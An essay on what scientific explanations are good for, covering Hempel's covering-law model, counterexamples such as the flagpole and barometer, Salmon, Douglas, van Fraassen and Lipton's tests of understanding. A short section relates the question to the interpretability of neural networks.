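# What explanations are good for, and what that means for the interpretability of machine learning

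## What does it mean to ask what an explanation is good for?

An explanation is an answer to a why-question, such as why the sky is blue, why a bridge fell, or why prices rise when one firm corners a market. Philosophers of science have studied explanations closely since the 1940s, but mostly their form, meaning what a set of statements must be like to explain something. Fewer have studied what people gain from having explanations, given that they could often get by with knowing what happened and predicting what will happen next. For a long time this question interested mainly philosophers and psychologists, but it is now also a practical problem for computer scientists, who build systems that predict very well but that nobody can fully explain.

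### The vocabulary

In ordinary English, people "explain" what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why they made a decision, when they are really justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets these uses aside, as most philosophers do, and covers only explanations of why things happen. These can be explanations of a single event, such as a traffic accident, or of a regularity, such as the fact that monopolies charge more than competing firms.

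Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper set the terms of the modern discussion, called what is to be explained the *explanandum* and what does the explaining the *explanans*. For example, the explanandum might be that the daytime sky looks blue. The explanans is then that sunlight contains all the colours, that air molecules scatter blue light much more strongly than red, and that the light reaching the eye from a patch of sky away from the sun is therefore mostly blue. For Hempel and Oppenheim, both parts were sentences. Later writers often use "explanandum" for the event itself, but the difference matters little here.

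A statement can be accurate and well supported without explaining anything. The encyclopedia's example is a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance flawlessly but doesn't explain why the species came to look or behave that way.

The word "explanation" has a second, more important ambiguity. It can mean an act of explaining or a piece of information, which may never be passed on. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), borrows a way to tell them apart by asking which questions make sense for each. We can ask how long an act took and whether anyone interrupted it, and we can ask who first thought of a piece of information. The two could have different benefits. A student might profit from the effort of explaining something to herself whether or not the finished explanation is worth keeping.

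A prediction is a claim about something not yet observed, based on what we already know. Astronomers can work out where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. Hempel thought that a derivation like this could serve as an explanation or a prediction, depending only on whether we already knew its conclusion. But we can make many predictions without knowing what explains the outcome. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water without knowing that the moon affects the tides.

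Everything else rests on the distinction between knowing *that* something is so and understanding *why* it is so. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example that we all know the sky is sometimes blue, but few of us understand why. People who ask why something is so usually know already that it is, so they must want something more than that knowledge. Asking what an explanation is good for is largely asking what more they want.

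### Two questions that are easy to run together

One can ask what makes an explanation a good one. One can also ask why anyone should want explanations, good ones included.

Hempel's theory shows how different it is to ask what makes an explanation good and to ask what explanations are good for. On his account, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. Anyone can apply this test, and the calculation of Mars's position passes it. But a person could accept the theory, check the calculation against it, and still have no idea why the explanation is worth having. Hempel needed a separate claim to explain that. He held that such an argument shows that the event was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances, and that this is the sense in which we understand the event.

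Knowing what explanations are for gives us a standard for judging them. If their purpose is to show that events were to be expected, good explanations raise the probability of what happened. If it is to give us control over events, good explanations identify things somebody could have changed. Without such a standard, people who disagree about what counts as a good explanation have little to appeal to except their reactions to examples.

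Another question is why we should take an explanation's being good as a sign that it is *true*. Lewens (2008) reports in *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Peter Lipton, that Lipton took care to separate this question from that of what makes an explanation good. The two are different because an explanation can be very satisfying and still be false.

### Worth having for itself, or for what it leads to

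Something has *intrinsic* value if it is worth having for its own sake and *instrumental* value if it is worth having for what it leads to. Friendship is a fair example of intrinsic value and money is the usual example of instrumental value, but a thing can have both.

Some writers value explanations for their practical use, and others for satisfying curiosity. *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, collects examples of both views, including one of each from Hempel. In their 1948 paper, Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that explanation is important because of its predictive force, since research aims to anticipate events and to some extent control them. In 1962 Hempel described two separate motives for science, a practical one and an "insatiable intellectual curiosity", and linked explanation to the second. The social psychologist Fritz Heider said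 that if he found sand on his desk, he would want to know the reason, and not from idle curiosity. He could hope for a stable environment and some control over it only if he traced the sand to its underlying cause.

The intrinsic view needs some care in wording. People who hold it usually value the understanding they get from an explanation, since hardly anyone values a string of sentences for its own sake.

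The two kinds of value call for different evidence. If explanations are useful, as Lombrozo points out, they should have measurable effects. For example, people who explain should learn faster or predict better. Measuring such effects could not settle whether understanding is worth having for its own sake. That depends on whether people would have reason to want it even if it changed nothing else, which is more a matter for argument than for measurement.

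### Peter Lipton's answer, and the doctor's answer

Peter Lipton (1954–2007) held the chair in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge and was best known for his book *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He first published his essay on what explanations are good for in a volume edited by Giora Hon and Sam Rakover (Lipton 2001). John Cornwell (2004) reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Explanations*, a collection whose other chapters are mostly by scientists.

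He argues that explanations provide understanding, which is good for its own sake, and that in very many cases understanding why something happened is simply knowing what caused it. Causes explain their effects but not the reverse, perhaps because only a cause can make the difference between something happening and not happening. Explaining also helps people find out what the causes are, since they do this by asking which hypothesis, if true, would best explain what they have observed.

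He was more confident in some of these claims than in others. He reached the first by comparing five conceptions of understanding, and he granted that some explanations, such as mathematical ones, cite no causes. He said he was "far from confident" about the second.

People can accept an explanation that gives them no understanding, so it isn't enough to say that explanations are good because they give understanding. In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a troupe acts out a medical student's examination. The doctors ask why opium puts people to sleep, the student replies that it has a "dormative virtue" (a power to make the senses drowsy), and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Philosophers have used the phrase ever since as a standard example of an explanation that fails.

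They disagree about what is wrong with it. Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, sorts the complaints, two of which form a dilemma. If the dormitive virtue is just the fact that opium reliably sends people to sleep, the student has repeated the question. If it is some further thing inside the opium that causes the sleep, he has named something whose nature is unknown, and the doctors know no more than before.

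The claim that explanations are good because they give understanding has the same problem. If "understanding" means whatever a good explanation leaves a person with, the claim is circular. Lipton remarks that it amounts to little more than saying we value explanations for their explanatory power. If "understanding" means a distinct state of mind, perhaps the feeling of something becoming clear, we still need to say what that state is and why we should value it so highly.

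The student's answer has some content by Lewis's test, which is whether an answer rules anything out. It rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and that the merchants who sell it secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. The sentence about understanding also rules out a few things, such as the idea that people offer explanations only to look clever. But it rules out too little for anyone to use it to tell a valuable explanation from a worthless one.

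We can avoid this circularity by describing understanding in terms that do not already contain the idea of explaining. Peter Lipton used causation, making a difference, and inference, each of which he thought was independent enough of explanation. For example, we can say that a spark caused a fire, or that there would have been no fire without it, and not mention explaining at all. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel and his allies placed "explanation", "law" and "cause" in one family of poorly understood concepts and thought it circular to define any of them by another. By that standard, defining understanding through causes only shifts the problem to a related concept. Lipton conceded that philosophers have no adequate account of causation, but he replied that we use things we cannot yet explain to explain other things all the time. That is true, and it seems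 enough to show that his answer is more informative than the student's.

Someone who asks "Why do we want explanations?" may want a justification, or may want to know what caused human beings to ask why so compulsively. Lipton thought that the usefulness of explaining might answer the second question too. Saying that a polar bear's fur is white for camouflage is short for saying that white fur helped earlier bears survive and so led to more white bears. Similarly, the habit of explaining may persist because it helps people discover causes. Even if this historical conjecture is right, it does not show that every explanation is useful. Lipton himself compares our desire for explanations to the habit of saving things that might be useful, which can lead people to collect stamps.

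### How the question became practical

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The first list might give the brightness of every dot in a photograph, and the second might give scores for "cat" and "dog". The network computes the second list from the first through a long series of multiplications and additions, broken up by a simple operation such as replacing every negative result with zero. The scores for a given photograph depend on the numbers the network multiplies by, which engineers call its weights. A large network has billions of them.

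The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and moves on to more examples, often millions of them. Programmers write this procedure but not the rule that the trained network follows, and they usually could not say what that rule is.

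A team can still measure how well its network predicts by testing it on examples kept out of the training. So the team may know, on excellent evidence, *that* the network gets nearly every case right, while no one on the team understands *why* it does. This is the gap between knowing and understanding again. Lewis called the whole truth about an event's causes its "whole explanation", and thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know so much. Yet anyone with the network's file can produce something close to a whole explanation of what happens inside the network, by printing every weight and every intermediate sum. The printout would run to billions of lines of arithmetic, and a person who read them all would probably understand the network no better. Most of the causes of a car crash are lost, whereas the causes inside the network are all on record, but we lack an account of them that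 a person can understand.

*Interpretability* is research that tries to supply such accounts by making the behaviour or inner workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who shares only a surname with the philosopher, has written about it.

Suppose a hospital has a network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia, and it did well on the test images. A doctor wants to know whether she can rely on it next month, when a new X-ray machine arrives, because the score may depend on a mark the old machine leaves on its images rather than on the lungs. If it does depend on the mark, the engineer who maintains the network wants to know what to change. A patient with a high score wants to know what in his X-ray raised it. A biologist suspects that the network has picked up a sign of the disease that no radiologist has noticed, and wants to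 know what it is. Saying that interpretability will help all of them "understand the model" is uninformative, because each needs to know something different. A method that shades the parts of the image with the most influence on the score might satisfy the patient without helping the engineer decide what to change.

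## What does an explanation give that a prediction does not?

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) thought that a good explanation and a good prediction were the same argument, differing mostly in timing. Hardly any philosophers now accept this view, but it is still the best place to start because it is definite enough to test against cases.

### One argument, used twice

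One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and has more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass, so its level rises. Some statements in this account describe particular conditions, for instance that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury. Others are general laws about how much glass and mercury expand and how badly glass conducts heat. If we state all of them fully, it follows logically that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

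They proposed a general schema:

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular conditions  }
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws           }  explanans
------------------------------------------
E                  what happened             explanandum
```

Philosophers call this the covering-law model because the laws "cover" the case. An explanation must be a deduction from true premises, and the deduction must need at least one law. The premises must also be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. Hempel and Oppenheim chose to require true premises, rather than premises that the evidence strongly supports, because otherwise an account could be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, when contrary evidence turned up. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct.

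Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), illustrates the model with the path of a cannonball, and we can add numbers to her example. If a gun fires a ball at 100 metres per second and 45 degrees over level ground, with no air resistance, the ball starts out moving upward at 70.7 metres per second and forward at the same speed. Gravity slows the upward motion by 9.8 metres per second every second, so the ball reaches its highest point after about 7.2 seconds and takes as long again to come down. Nothing slows its forward motion, so it travels forward 70.7 metres every second for about 14.4 seconds and lands about 1,020 metres away.

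This calculation can serve as a prediction or an explanation, with the same laws, conditions and deduction in both cases. A gunner can use it before firing to predict where the ball will land, and an officer who finds the ball 1,020 metres from the gun can use it to explain why it landed there.

Philosophers came to call this idea the *symmetry thesis*. Douglas thinks the name probably comes from a 1959 paper by Norwood Russell Hanson. The thesis combines two claims, which Suchting's *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* examines separately. The first is that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that any adequate predictive argument could serve as an explanation. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and each counterexample below counts against only one.

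Hempel and Oppenheim held strictly that a complete explanation of an event could also have been used to predict it. People say that a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. The remark contains no laws and too few of the conditions. They considered it at best an incomplete explanation, which more research might fill out.

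Their remark that explanation owes its importance to its "potential predictive force" comes just before the burst tyre example in the 1948 text. Hempel left that paragraph out when he reprinted the paper in his 1965 collection. Douglas takes the deletion as one of several signs that philosophers were losing interest in prediction. Another is that Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) calls explanation the distinctive aim of science and discusses prediction only to argue that the social sciences have no special trouble with it. The deletion alone is weak evidence about Hempel's own views. His *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) still used one covering-law model for both deductive explanation and deductive prediction, but by 1964 he had added a note to an older essay saying that the structural identity of the two needed "certain qualifications".

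### Predictions that explain nothing

The 1948 paper had little influence for about ten years. According to *The First Decade (1948-57)*, part of a history of the subject by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, the paper drew only one major critical article in that time, by Israel Scheffler in 1957. Scheffler pointed out that we can predict things successfully without an adequate explanation of them. Some reliable predictions do not even use a law. A commuter whose train has been late every Monday this year can reasonably expect it to be late next Monday, even without knowing why.

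The symmetry thesis faces problems even if, as a defender can reply, it was only ever about predictions from laws. When a barometer falls sharply, a storm usually follows. If we treat this regularity as a law, we can deduce the storm from the falling barometer, and the deduction has the form that the model requires. Yet the barometer does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

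One could object that barometers sometimes break, so no true law links their readings to the weather. The flagpole example leaves no room for this objection. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, gives it with figures: a pole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, the shadow and the ray of light that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. If the sun stands at an angle *a* above the horizon, then

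height = shadow × tan *a*.

Here *a* is about 53 degrees and its tangent is 4/3. From the height and the angle we can deduce that the shadow is 75 feet long, and this explains the shadow's length. We can deduce just as rigorously from the shadow and the angle that the pole is 100 feet high, but nobody would accept the shadow's length as the reason the pole is that high. At most, it explains how somebody came to know the height.

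The second deduction is a prediction in Douglas's sense, even though the pole is already standing. For her, whether a claim is a prediction depends on what the person making it knows, not on when the event takes place. A surveyor who works out the height of a pole she has never measured is predicting what a tape measure would show.

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gives the example of an air mattress that someone has blown up. If we know its volume, pressure and temperature afterward, we can use the ideal gas law to calculate how much air the person blew in, but it would be strange to say that the later pressure explains the earlier blowing. In another of his examples, a man takes his wife's birth control pills all year and does not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, so we could have deduced the outcome in advance, but the pills made no difference to it.

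These cases refute the claim that a good predictive argument could always serve as an explanation, but leave open whether every good explanation could have served as a prediction. They also suggest what the model lacks, since in each case the explanans omits whatever produced the result. Salmon holds that a law that only records a correlation itself needs explaining. He observes that long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides correlate with the position and phase of the moon. They could predict the tides but believed, rightly in his view, that they did not understand them. Newton's gravity supplied the missing connection.

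### Explanations that could not have predicted

Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary biology explains a great deal and does not aim to predict. For example, biologists can describe conditions, such as a shortage of food near the ground, in which natural selection would lead to giraffes with long necks. But as van Fraassen notes, they had no independent knowledge that shortages of the right kind took place. A biologist watching the giraffe's ancestors could not have deduced that long necks would evolve.

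This counts against the claim that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but it is less clear how much, because Hempel and Oppenheim could treat the giraffe like the burst tyre. They could reply that biologists have only a sketch of an explanation, and could have predicted the neck if they had known all the conditions and laws. The symmetry thesis requires the explanation of an event to be able to predict that event, so evolutionary theory's many successful predictions about other things, such as fossils, do not help the thesis.

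Hanson's cases from quantum physics are harder to dismiss. He argued that quantum mechanics explains single events even though the theory itself rules out predicting them. Van Fraassen's example is uranium-238, which has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so a given atom has about a one in 6.5 billion chance of decaying in the coming year. If it does decay, we can explain this by saying that it was a uranium atom, with a structure that makes it liable to decay spontaneously. On the standard reading of the theory, no further facts would have let us predict when. Einstein and some other physicists thought the theory must be incomplete, and anyone who agrees can still hope to save the thesis. But the thesis would then depend on how physics turns out, which is a problem for a claim about the logic of explanation.

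Hempel tried to allow for chance with a statistical model of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this model counts an event as explained if the explanation makes it highly probable. A patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection would qualify if most patients who take penicillin recover. The uranium atom still fails this test. So does paresis, an illness that only people with latent, untreated syphilis get, and that few of them get. A doctor would cite the syphilis to explain a patient's paresis, though she could not have told him to expect it. Salmon adds the American soldiers who watched an atomic test called Smokey at close range in 1957. Of 2,235 men, eight developed leukaemia, which is well under one in a hundred but more than normal. The radiation can explain a man's leukaemia even though he was very likely not to develop it. In a 1976 postscript,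 Hempel withdrew the requirement of high probability.

Peter Railton's diagnosis of these cases seems right. Hempel had said that an explanation shows an event "was to be expected" given the laws. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, published in 1989, Salmon reports Railton's point that this confuses an event's falling under laws with its being likely. We know the law that governs the uranium atom's decay, even though the decay was extremely unlikely. Railton kept the requirement that an explanation cite laws but dropped the requirement that it show the event was to be expected. If he is right, an explanation tells us how an event fits into the way the world works, which may or may not be enough to forecast it.

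### Would a being that predicts everything ask why?

Even if explanation and prediction are different, prediction might be all we need. Salmon's 1978 paper, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, is about this worry. He used a thought experiment from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace's demon knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and it can do any calculation. In a world without chance, it can work out everything that has happened or will happen. Salmon asked whether the demon's scientific knowledge would be complete.

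The question is especially hard for anyone who thinks explanations are arguments, because Laplace's demon already has all the arguments. On the covering-law model, each of the demon's predictions becomes an explanation once the event happens. Anyone who thinks the demon still lacks something has to look for it in something other than arguments.

Salmon thought it might lack knowledge of "the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world". In the soldiers' case the mechanism is a chain of events. A neutron hits a uranium atom in the bomb, the atom splits and emits a gamma ray, and the ray crosses the desert and alters a cell in a soldier's body in a way that makes him susceptible to leukaemia. Someone could know exactly how the rate of leukaemia falls with distance from the blast without knowing anything about this chain.

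Salmon's other main example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which is a standard quantity of a substance. One way to find it is to watch smoke particles jiggling in a gas. A quite different way is to pass an electric current through a solution of a silver salt until it has deposited one mole of silver, which takes 96,487 coulombs of charge. Dividing that by the charge on one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives about 6.02 × 10²³. The smoke method gives the same number, within experimental error. Salmon argues that if there were no atoms or molecules, this agreement would be as miraculous as if the number of grapes harvested in California each year always equaled the number of coffee beans harvested in Brazil.

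These examples make a good case that mechanisms matter to us, but they do less to show that the demon lacks anything. It knows the exact state of the universe, including every molecule and gamma ray, so it could follow the ray from the bomb to the cell. At most it might fail to notice which of the many regularities it knows are causal. Salmon came to see this difficulty, and in *The Fourth Decade* he called the demon "a particularly inept way to put the question", because the demon "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'" People ask why when something puzzles them, and nothing puzzles a being whose knowledge has no gaps. He thought a good question remained, namely what makes only some true information explanatory.

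His concession may show only that the demon already knows why and so has no need to ask. Someone who understands why the sky is blue doesn't ask about it either, and that doesn't make the understanding worthless.

We can test whether prediction is enough by considering a man who has only predictions. He owns an almanac that correctly lists every future event but contains no laws or reasons. He need never be surprised, but he could still wonder why the events happen. He also couldn't look up what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, which he would need to know to control anything. The demon is a poor test because it has much more than its predictions.

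### Explanations as a way of thinking up predictions

Douglas grants that it is unclear why the demon would want explanations, but she replies that we, unlike the demon, find the world too complicated to hold in our heads. Even with a complete list of the facts, we would not know what to do with it. Explanations reduce the complexity to something we can think with. We can then work out what ought to happen in circumstances nobody has looked at yet, and check. If the prediction fails, we revise the explanation. Douglas does not base the value of explanations on our *sense* of understanding, which the philosopher J. D. Trout argued can come from overconfidence and hindsight.

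She goes through four kinds of explanation to show that each does this job. A covering-law explanation does it by deduction from laws and conditions. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted because the calculation had left out another planet, Neptune, so the mistake was in the conditions. When Mercury strayed, the mistake was in the law itself. Because the explanation separated the law from the conditions, astronomers had definite places to look for the mistake.

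Causal explanations let us work out what a process will do next. If low air pressure causes rain, we should expect rain where the pressure is low. We soon find that this expectation is often wrong, because temperature and moisture also matter. When we add them to the explanation, our forecasts improve.

A mechanistic explanation describes parts and what they do. Someone who knows that heart valves stop blood from flowing backward can work out what should happen if one leaks, even if she has never seen a patient with a leaking valve. If a patient's condition differs from what she expected, she can check her understanding of each part to look for the mistake.

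Unifying explanations bring different subjects under one theory, which allows new predictions where those subjects overlap. Before Newton, Galileo's laws covered falling bodies and Kepler's covered planets, and it was unclear which applied to a meteorite. Newton's theory covers both, so we can use it to predict the meteorite's motion too. Evolutionary theory also brings together different subjects, including geology, the distribution of species and genetics. Douglas uses it against Scriven because it predicts which fossils we should find in rocks of a given age, and that we should not find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

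Her claim is much weaker than the symmetry thesis. An explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, as long as it helps us predict something else, whether by deduction or by other means such as analogy. Her claim therefore allows for explanations that could not have predicted their events. Nobody can predict when a given uranium atom will decay, but we can use the physics that explains its decay to predict what fraction of a large sample will have decayed in a thousand years. A doctor who blames a patient's paresis on syphilis could not have foreseen the illness, but she can predict that the next patient with paresis will turn out to have had syphilis too.

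The barometer is more of a problem for Douglas. She holds that we should judge the strength of an explanation by its ability to generate new predictions. But the rule that storms follow falling barometers generates a new prediction every time a barometer falls, and a tide table contains hundreds, yet neither explains anything. Douglas could reply that "low pressure brings storms" leads to more kinds of prediction, such as what happens when a barometer breaks or is put in a sealed chamber. It does, but because low pressure is the cause. So we need some other way to tell which accounts are explanations before we can credit them with producing predictions, and Douglas takes this from the four existing theories of explanation. She is best read as describing what scientific explanations are good for and leaving the question of what they are to others.

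Scientists may not always use explanations the way Douglas describes. In *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland looks at hypotheses about particular past events. She finds that scientists often accept them without any successful predictions and rarely reject them when predictions fail. The predictions are typically too vague to be strong tests. Douglas could reply that she counts claims about evidence still in the ground as predictions. But a claim so vague that nearly anything in the ground would fit it cannot provide the check on our imagination that she wants from a prediction.

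### Van Fraassen: explanation as a bonus

Van Fraassen also connects the value of explanation to success with what we can observe, but differently. In the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, he argues that scientists who accept a theory need only believe that it is *empirically adequate*, roughly that it fits everything observable. They need not believe what it says about things that nobody can observe. He grants that explanatory power is a virtue in a theory, but calls it a *pragmatic* one, meaning that it concerns what people want to use the theory for and which questions interest them. It gives them a reason to use the theory but no extra reason to believe it.

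The obvious objection is that scientists who looked for explanations have made discoveries they would have missed if they had only tried to fit the observations. Van Fraassen mentions the search for the atomic structure that would explain why elements give off light only at certain frequencies. He agrees that such searches "paid off handsomely", but says the result was new theories that we have more reason to think empirically adequate. Looking for a good explanation is mostly looking for a theory that is simpler, more unified and more likely to fit the observations, and those merits are what make the search worthwhile for science.

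He supports this by looking at what scientists do when explanation competes with other goals. They insist that a theory be consistent, but not that it explain everything in its domain. Newton published his theory of gravity while admitting that he could not say what caused gravity. Scientists also don't always want an explanation, even when they could have one without losing accuracy. Quantum mechanics predicts that particles that have interacted will continue to behave in correlated ways when they are far apart, but it describes no mechanism for this. Some physicists have proposed hidden mechanisms, but other physicists are interested only in the proposals that lead to different predictions. According to van Fraassen, no one in physics was demanding a mechanism that would leave all the predictions unchanged.

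This last case is the strongest evidence in his book's section on explanation, since both the covering-law model and its critics would lead us to expect more interest in such a mechanism. Still, it may show only that physicists distrust explanations they cannot test, since a person can want very much to know why something happens and still decline to guess. Salmon would also say that, in the case of Avogadro's number, physicists did conclude that molecules exist, though van Fraassen thinks they had no need to.

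### Is any of the value explanation's own?

For van Fraassen, having a good explanation consists mostly in having a good theory, plus an interest in a particular question. For Douglas, explanation has a larger role, because people use it to get from a theory to predictions that no one has made before. Without it, they might have the theory and not see what follows from it. But this makes explanation useful for prediction, not necessarily valuable in itself. If we could get the predictions another way, it is unclear how much value explanation would still have on her account.

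A scientist who had the almanac would no longer need explanations to find out what will happen. Douglas can answer, I think fairly, that the almanac would be far too long for her to take in, and that she would still need explanations to organise it and to decide what to look up.

Better forecasts would not remove that need. But on her account, we organise the facts to see what they imply, so that we can test our theories and make better decisions. The value of organising them therefore still comes indirectly from prediction.

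Suppose an explanation yields no new predictions. Say geologists have established that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and have checked every consequence of this that anyone can think of. If explanations are only tools for producing predictions, this one has no further use, and we would lose nothing by forgetting it. Most people would disagree. Douglas could say that a good explanation always yields new predictions, which is plausible for evolutionary theory but less so for a single event 66 million years ago. Otherwise she has to attribute our continued interest to what she calls "mere psychological satisfaction".

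Some uses of explanation have little to do with either prediction or satisfaction. A soldier who watched the Smokey test and later developed leukaemia might want to know whether the radiation caused it because he is claiming compensation, and a forecast would not settle his claim. Douglas can accept this, since she limits her account to explanation in science, but it means that explanations are good for more than prediction.

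The dinosaurs are the harder case for her because the only thing left to value is knowing why they died. She describes understanding as, at least in part, an ability to see what a theory implies and to apply it. If understanding were only this ability, it would lose its point once there was nothing left to predict. Anyone who thinks it would still be worth having needs a different account of understanding.

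## What is it to understand why something happened?

Someone who knows why the dinosaurs died knows more than someone who knows only that they died, even if neither has anything left to predict. In his essay, Peter Lipton tries to say what the extra knowledge is. He starts from three features of explanation that he considers fairly uncontroversial and uses them to test five conceptions of understanding.

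### Three tests

An account of understanding must distinguish between knowing that something is so and understanding why. A person can know that the sky is blue without understanding why it is blue.

An account of understanding must also cope with the *why regress*, in which a child can follow almost any answer to a why-question with another "why?" In Lipton's example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go once around the earth, about 27 days. Most people could not say why the two times are equal (the earth's gravity slowed the moon's spin until they matched), but they have still learned why we see only one side. The regress is harmless because an explanation can give us understanding before anyone has explained it in turn. Lipton concludes that understanding is not like a substance that an explanation must contain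 before it can pass any on.

Finally, an account must allow *self-evidencing explanations*, in which the thing explained is an essential part of our evidence for the explanation. Lipton finds a teddy bear torn open and its stuffing all over the living room, and infers that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behaviour explains the mess, which is also the only direct evidence of that behaviour.

Astronomers reason in the same way about galaxies. When a galaxy is receding from us, the wavelengths of its light are stretched toward the red. At speeds far below that of light, the percentage increase in wavelength is about equal to the galaxy's speed as a percentage of the speed of light. Hydrogen gives off red light at 656.3 nanometres. If an astronomer finds this light at 662.9 nanometres, the wavelength has grown by 1 per cent, so the galaxy is receding at about 3,000 kilometres per second. The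 recession explains the red shift, even though the red shift may be her only evidence for the recession. This is circular in a way, but harmless, because explaining something is different from being evidence for it.

### Five conceptions and their scores

Understanding why something happened might consist in having a good reason to believe that it happened, in relating it to what is familiar, in fitting it into a unified picture, in seeing that it had to happen, or in knowing what caused it. Reasons and familiarity have to do with our beliefs, while necessity and causes have to do with the world. Unification could belong on either side, depending on how we define it. Lipton gives these verdicts:

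| | Reason | Familiarity | Unification | Necessity | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing versus understanding | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why regress | No | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
| Self-evidencing explanation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lipton's table is more definite than his text, and the text's caution is better justified. He writes only that the reason conception "may fail" all three tests. He calls it unclear whether familiarity allows self-evidencing explanations, and "less clear" whether necessity passes the test of the why regress, but the table has "no" for both.

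### A reason to believe and a reason why

Someone who asks "Why is Anna at home?" may want a reason to *believe* that she is at home, such as that her car is outside, or the reason *why* she is there, such as that she has the flu. On the reason conception, both are requests for a reason to believe. This view is attractive because it treats all why-questions alike and needs no metaphysical notions such as causation.

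In Lipton's counterexample, an honest and expert computer adviser tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, meaning that the computer has stored pieces of the same file in scattered places. You now have an excellent reason to believe that the disk is fragmented, but no idea why it is.

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, makes a similar objection to Hempel's idea that we understand an event when we see that it was to be expected. His counterexamples include the barometer, and he adds that the idea fits laws of nature even less well. A law does not happen at a particular time, so nobody can literally expect it. Showing that it "was to be expected" can only mean giving grounds for believing it, and a person can have those grounds without understanding why the law holds.

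The other two failures in the reason column are less certain. Lipton argues that H gives us a reason to believe E only if we also have a reason to believe H. If having a reason is the same as understanding, then H can explain E only once we understand H, and the regress is no longer harmless. But an astronomer who has measured the moon's spin and orbit has a reason to believe that the two times are equal. Under the reason conception, she can therefore use this fact to explain why we see only one side of the moon. The conception also wrongly implies that she understands why the times are equal, the same mistake as in the hard-disk example.

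Lipton also argues that if the red shift is our reason for believing in the recession, the recession cannot be our reason for believing in the red shift. This argument works against the conception as he states it, but not against Hempel's version, which was conditional. As Friedman explains it, someone who had known the laws and circumstances beforehand *would have had* grounds to expect the event. Someone who had known the galaxy's speed first would have had grounds to expect the red shift, and that reasoning is not circular. However, the barometer example still refutes Hempel's version.

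### Making things familiar

The physicist P. W. Bridgman held that to explain a situation is to reduce it to elements so familiar that we stop being curious. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, we picture invisible molecules as tiny billiard balls. Lipton finds some merit in this view because it separates knowing from understanding, since we can know things that still strike us as strange. It also fits the fact that surprise often leads people to ask why. Many people never wonder why the moon always shows us the same face, perhaps because they assume that it doesn't spin. When they learn that it must spin at exactly the right rate to do this, they want an explanation.

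The view that only familiar things can explain has trouble with the why regress if it also assumes that we already understand familiar things. Friedman doubts that we do, since most people are familiar with refrigerators and televisions but do not know why they behave as they do. His more damaging objection is that physics often explains the familiar by the unfamiliar. Everybody has seen light reflect and bend, but physicists explain this by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which is much less familiar.

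Lipton doubts that the familiarity view can account for self-evidencing explanations, because it would be odd for something surprising to be essential evidence for something familiar. But this happens with Rex. A dog that destroys toys is familiar, and the surprising mess is Lipton's evidence that it has happened again. We can be familiar with a *kind* of event without already knowing that a particular one has occurred. "Unclear" is therefore a fairer verdict than "no" on whether the view can account for these explanations. The familiarity view fails mainly because of physics.

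Some philosophers replaced familiarity, as the test of understanding, with what the scientists of a period find natural. Norwood Russell Hanson said that a new theory starts as a "black box" that scientists use only for calculating. It becomes a "grey box" as its predictions outdo those of its rivals, and finally a "glass box" that sets the standard for what counts as understanding. Friedman accepts that this view has a lot of historical support, but he wants a sense of understanding in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it, whatever their contemporaries found natural.

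### Fitting things together

Friedman proposes that we understand the world better when we have fewer independent facts to accept without explanation. Gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law, which gives the rate at which they diffuse, and they take particular amounts of heat to warm up. Before the kinetic theory, these were three separate brute facts. The theory lets us derive all three from the fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also yield Kepler's laws for planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. If the theory had yielded only the Boyle-Charles law, Friedman says, it would have replaced one brute fact with another and added nothing to our understanding.

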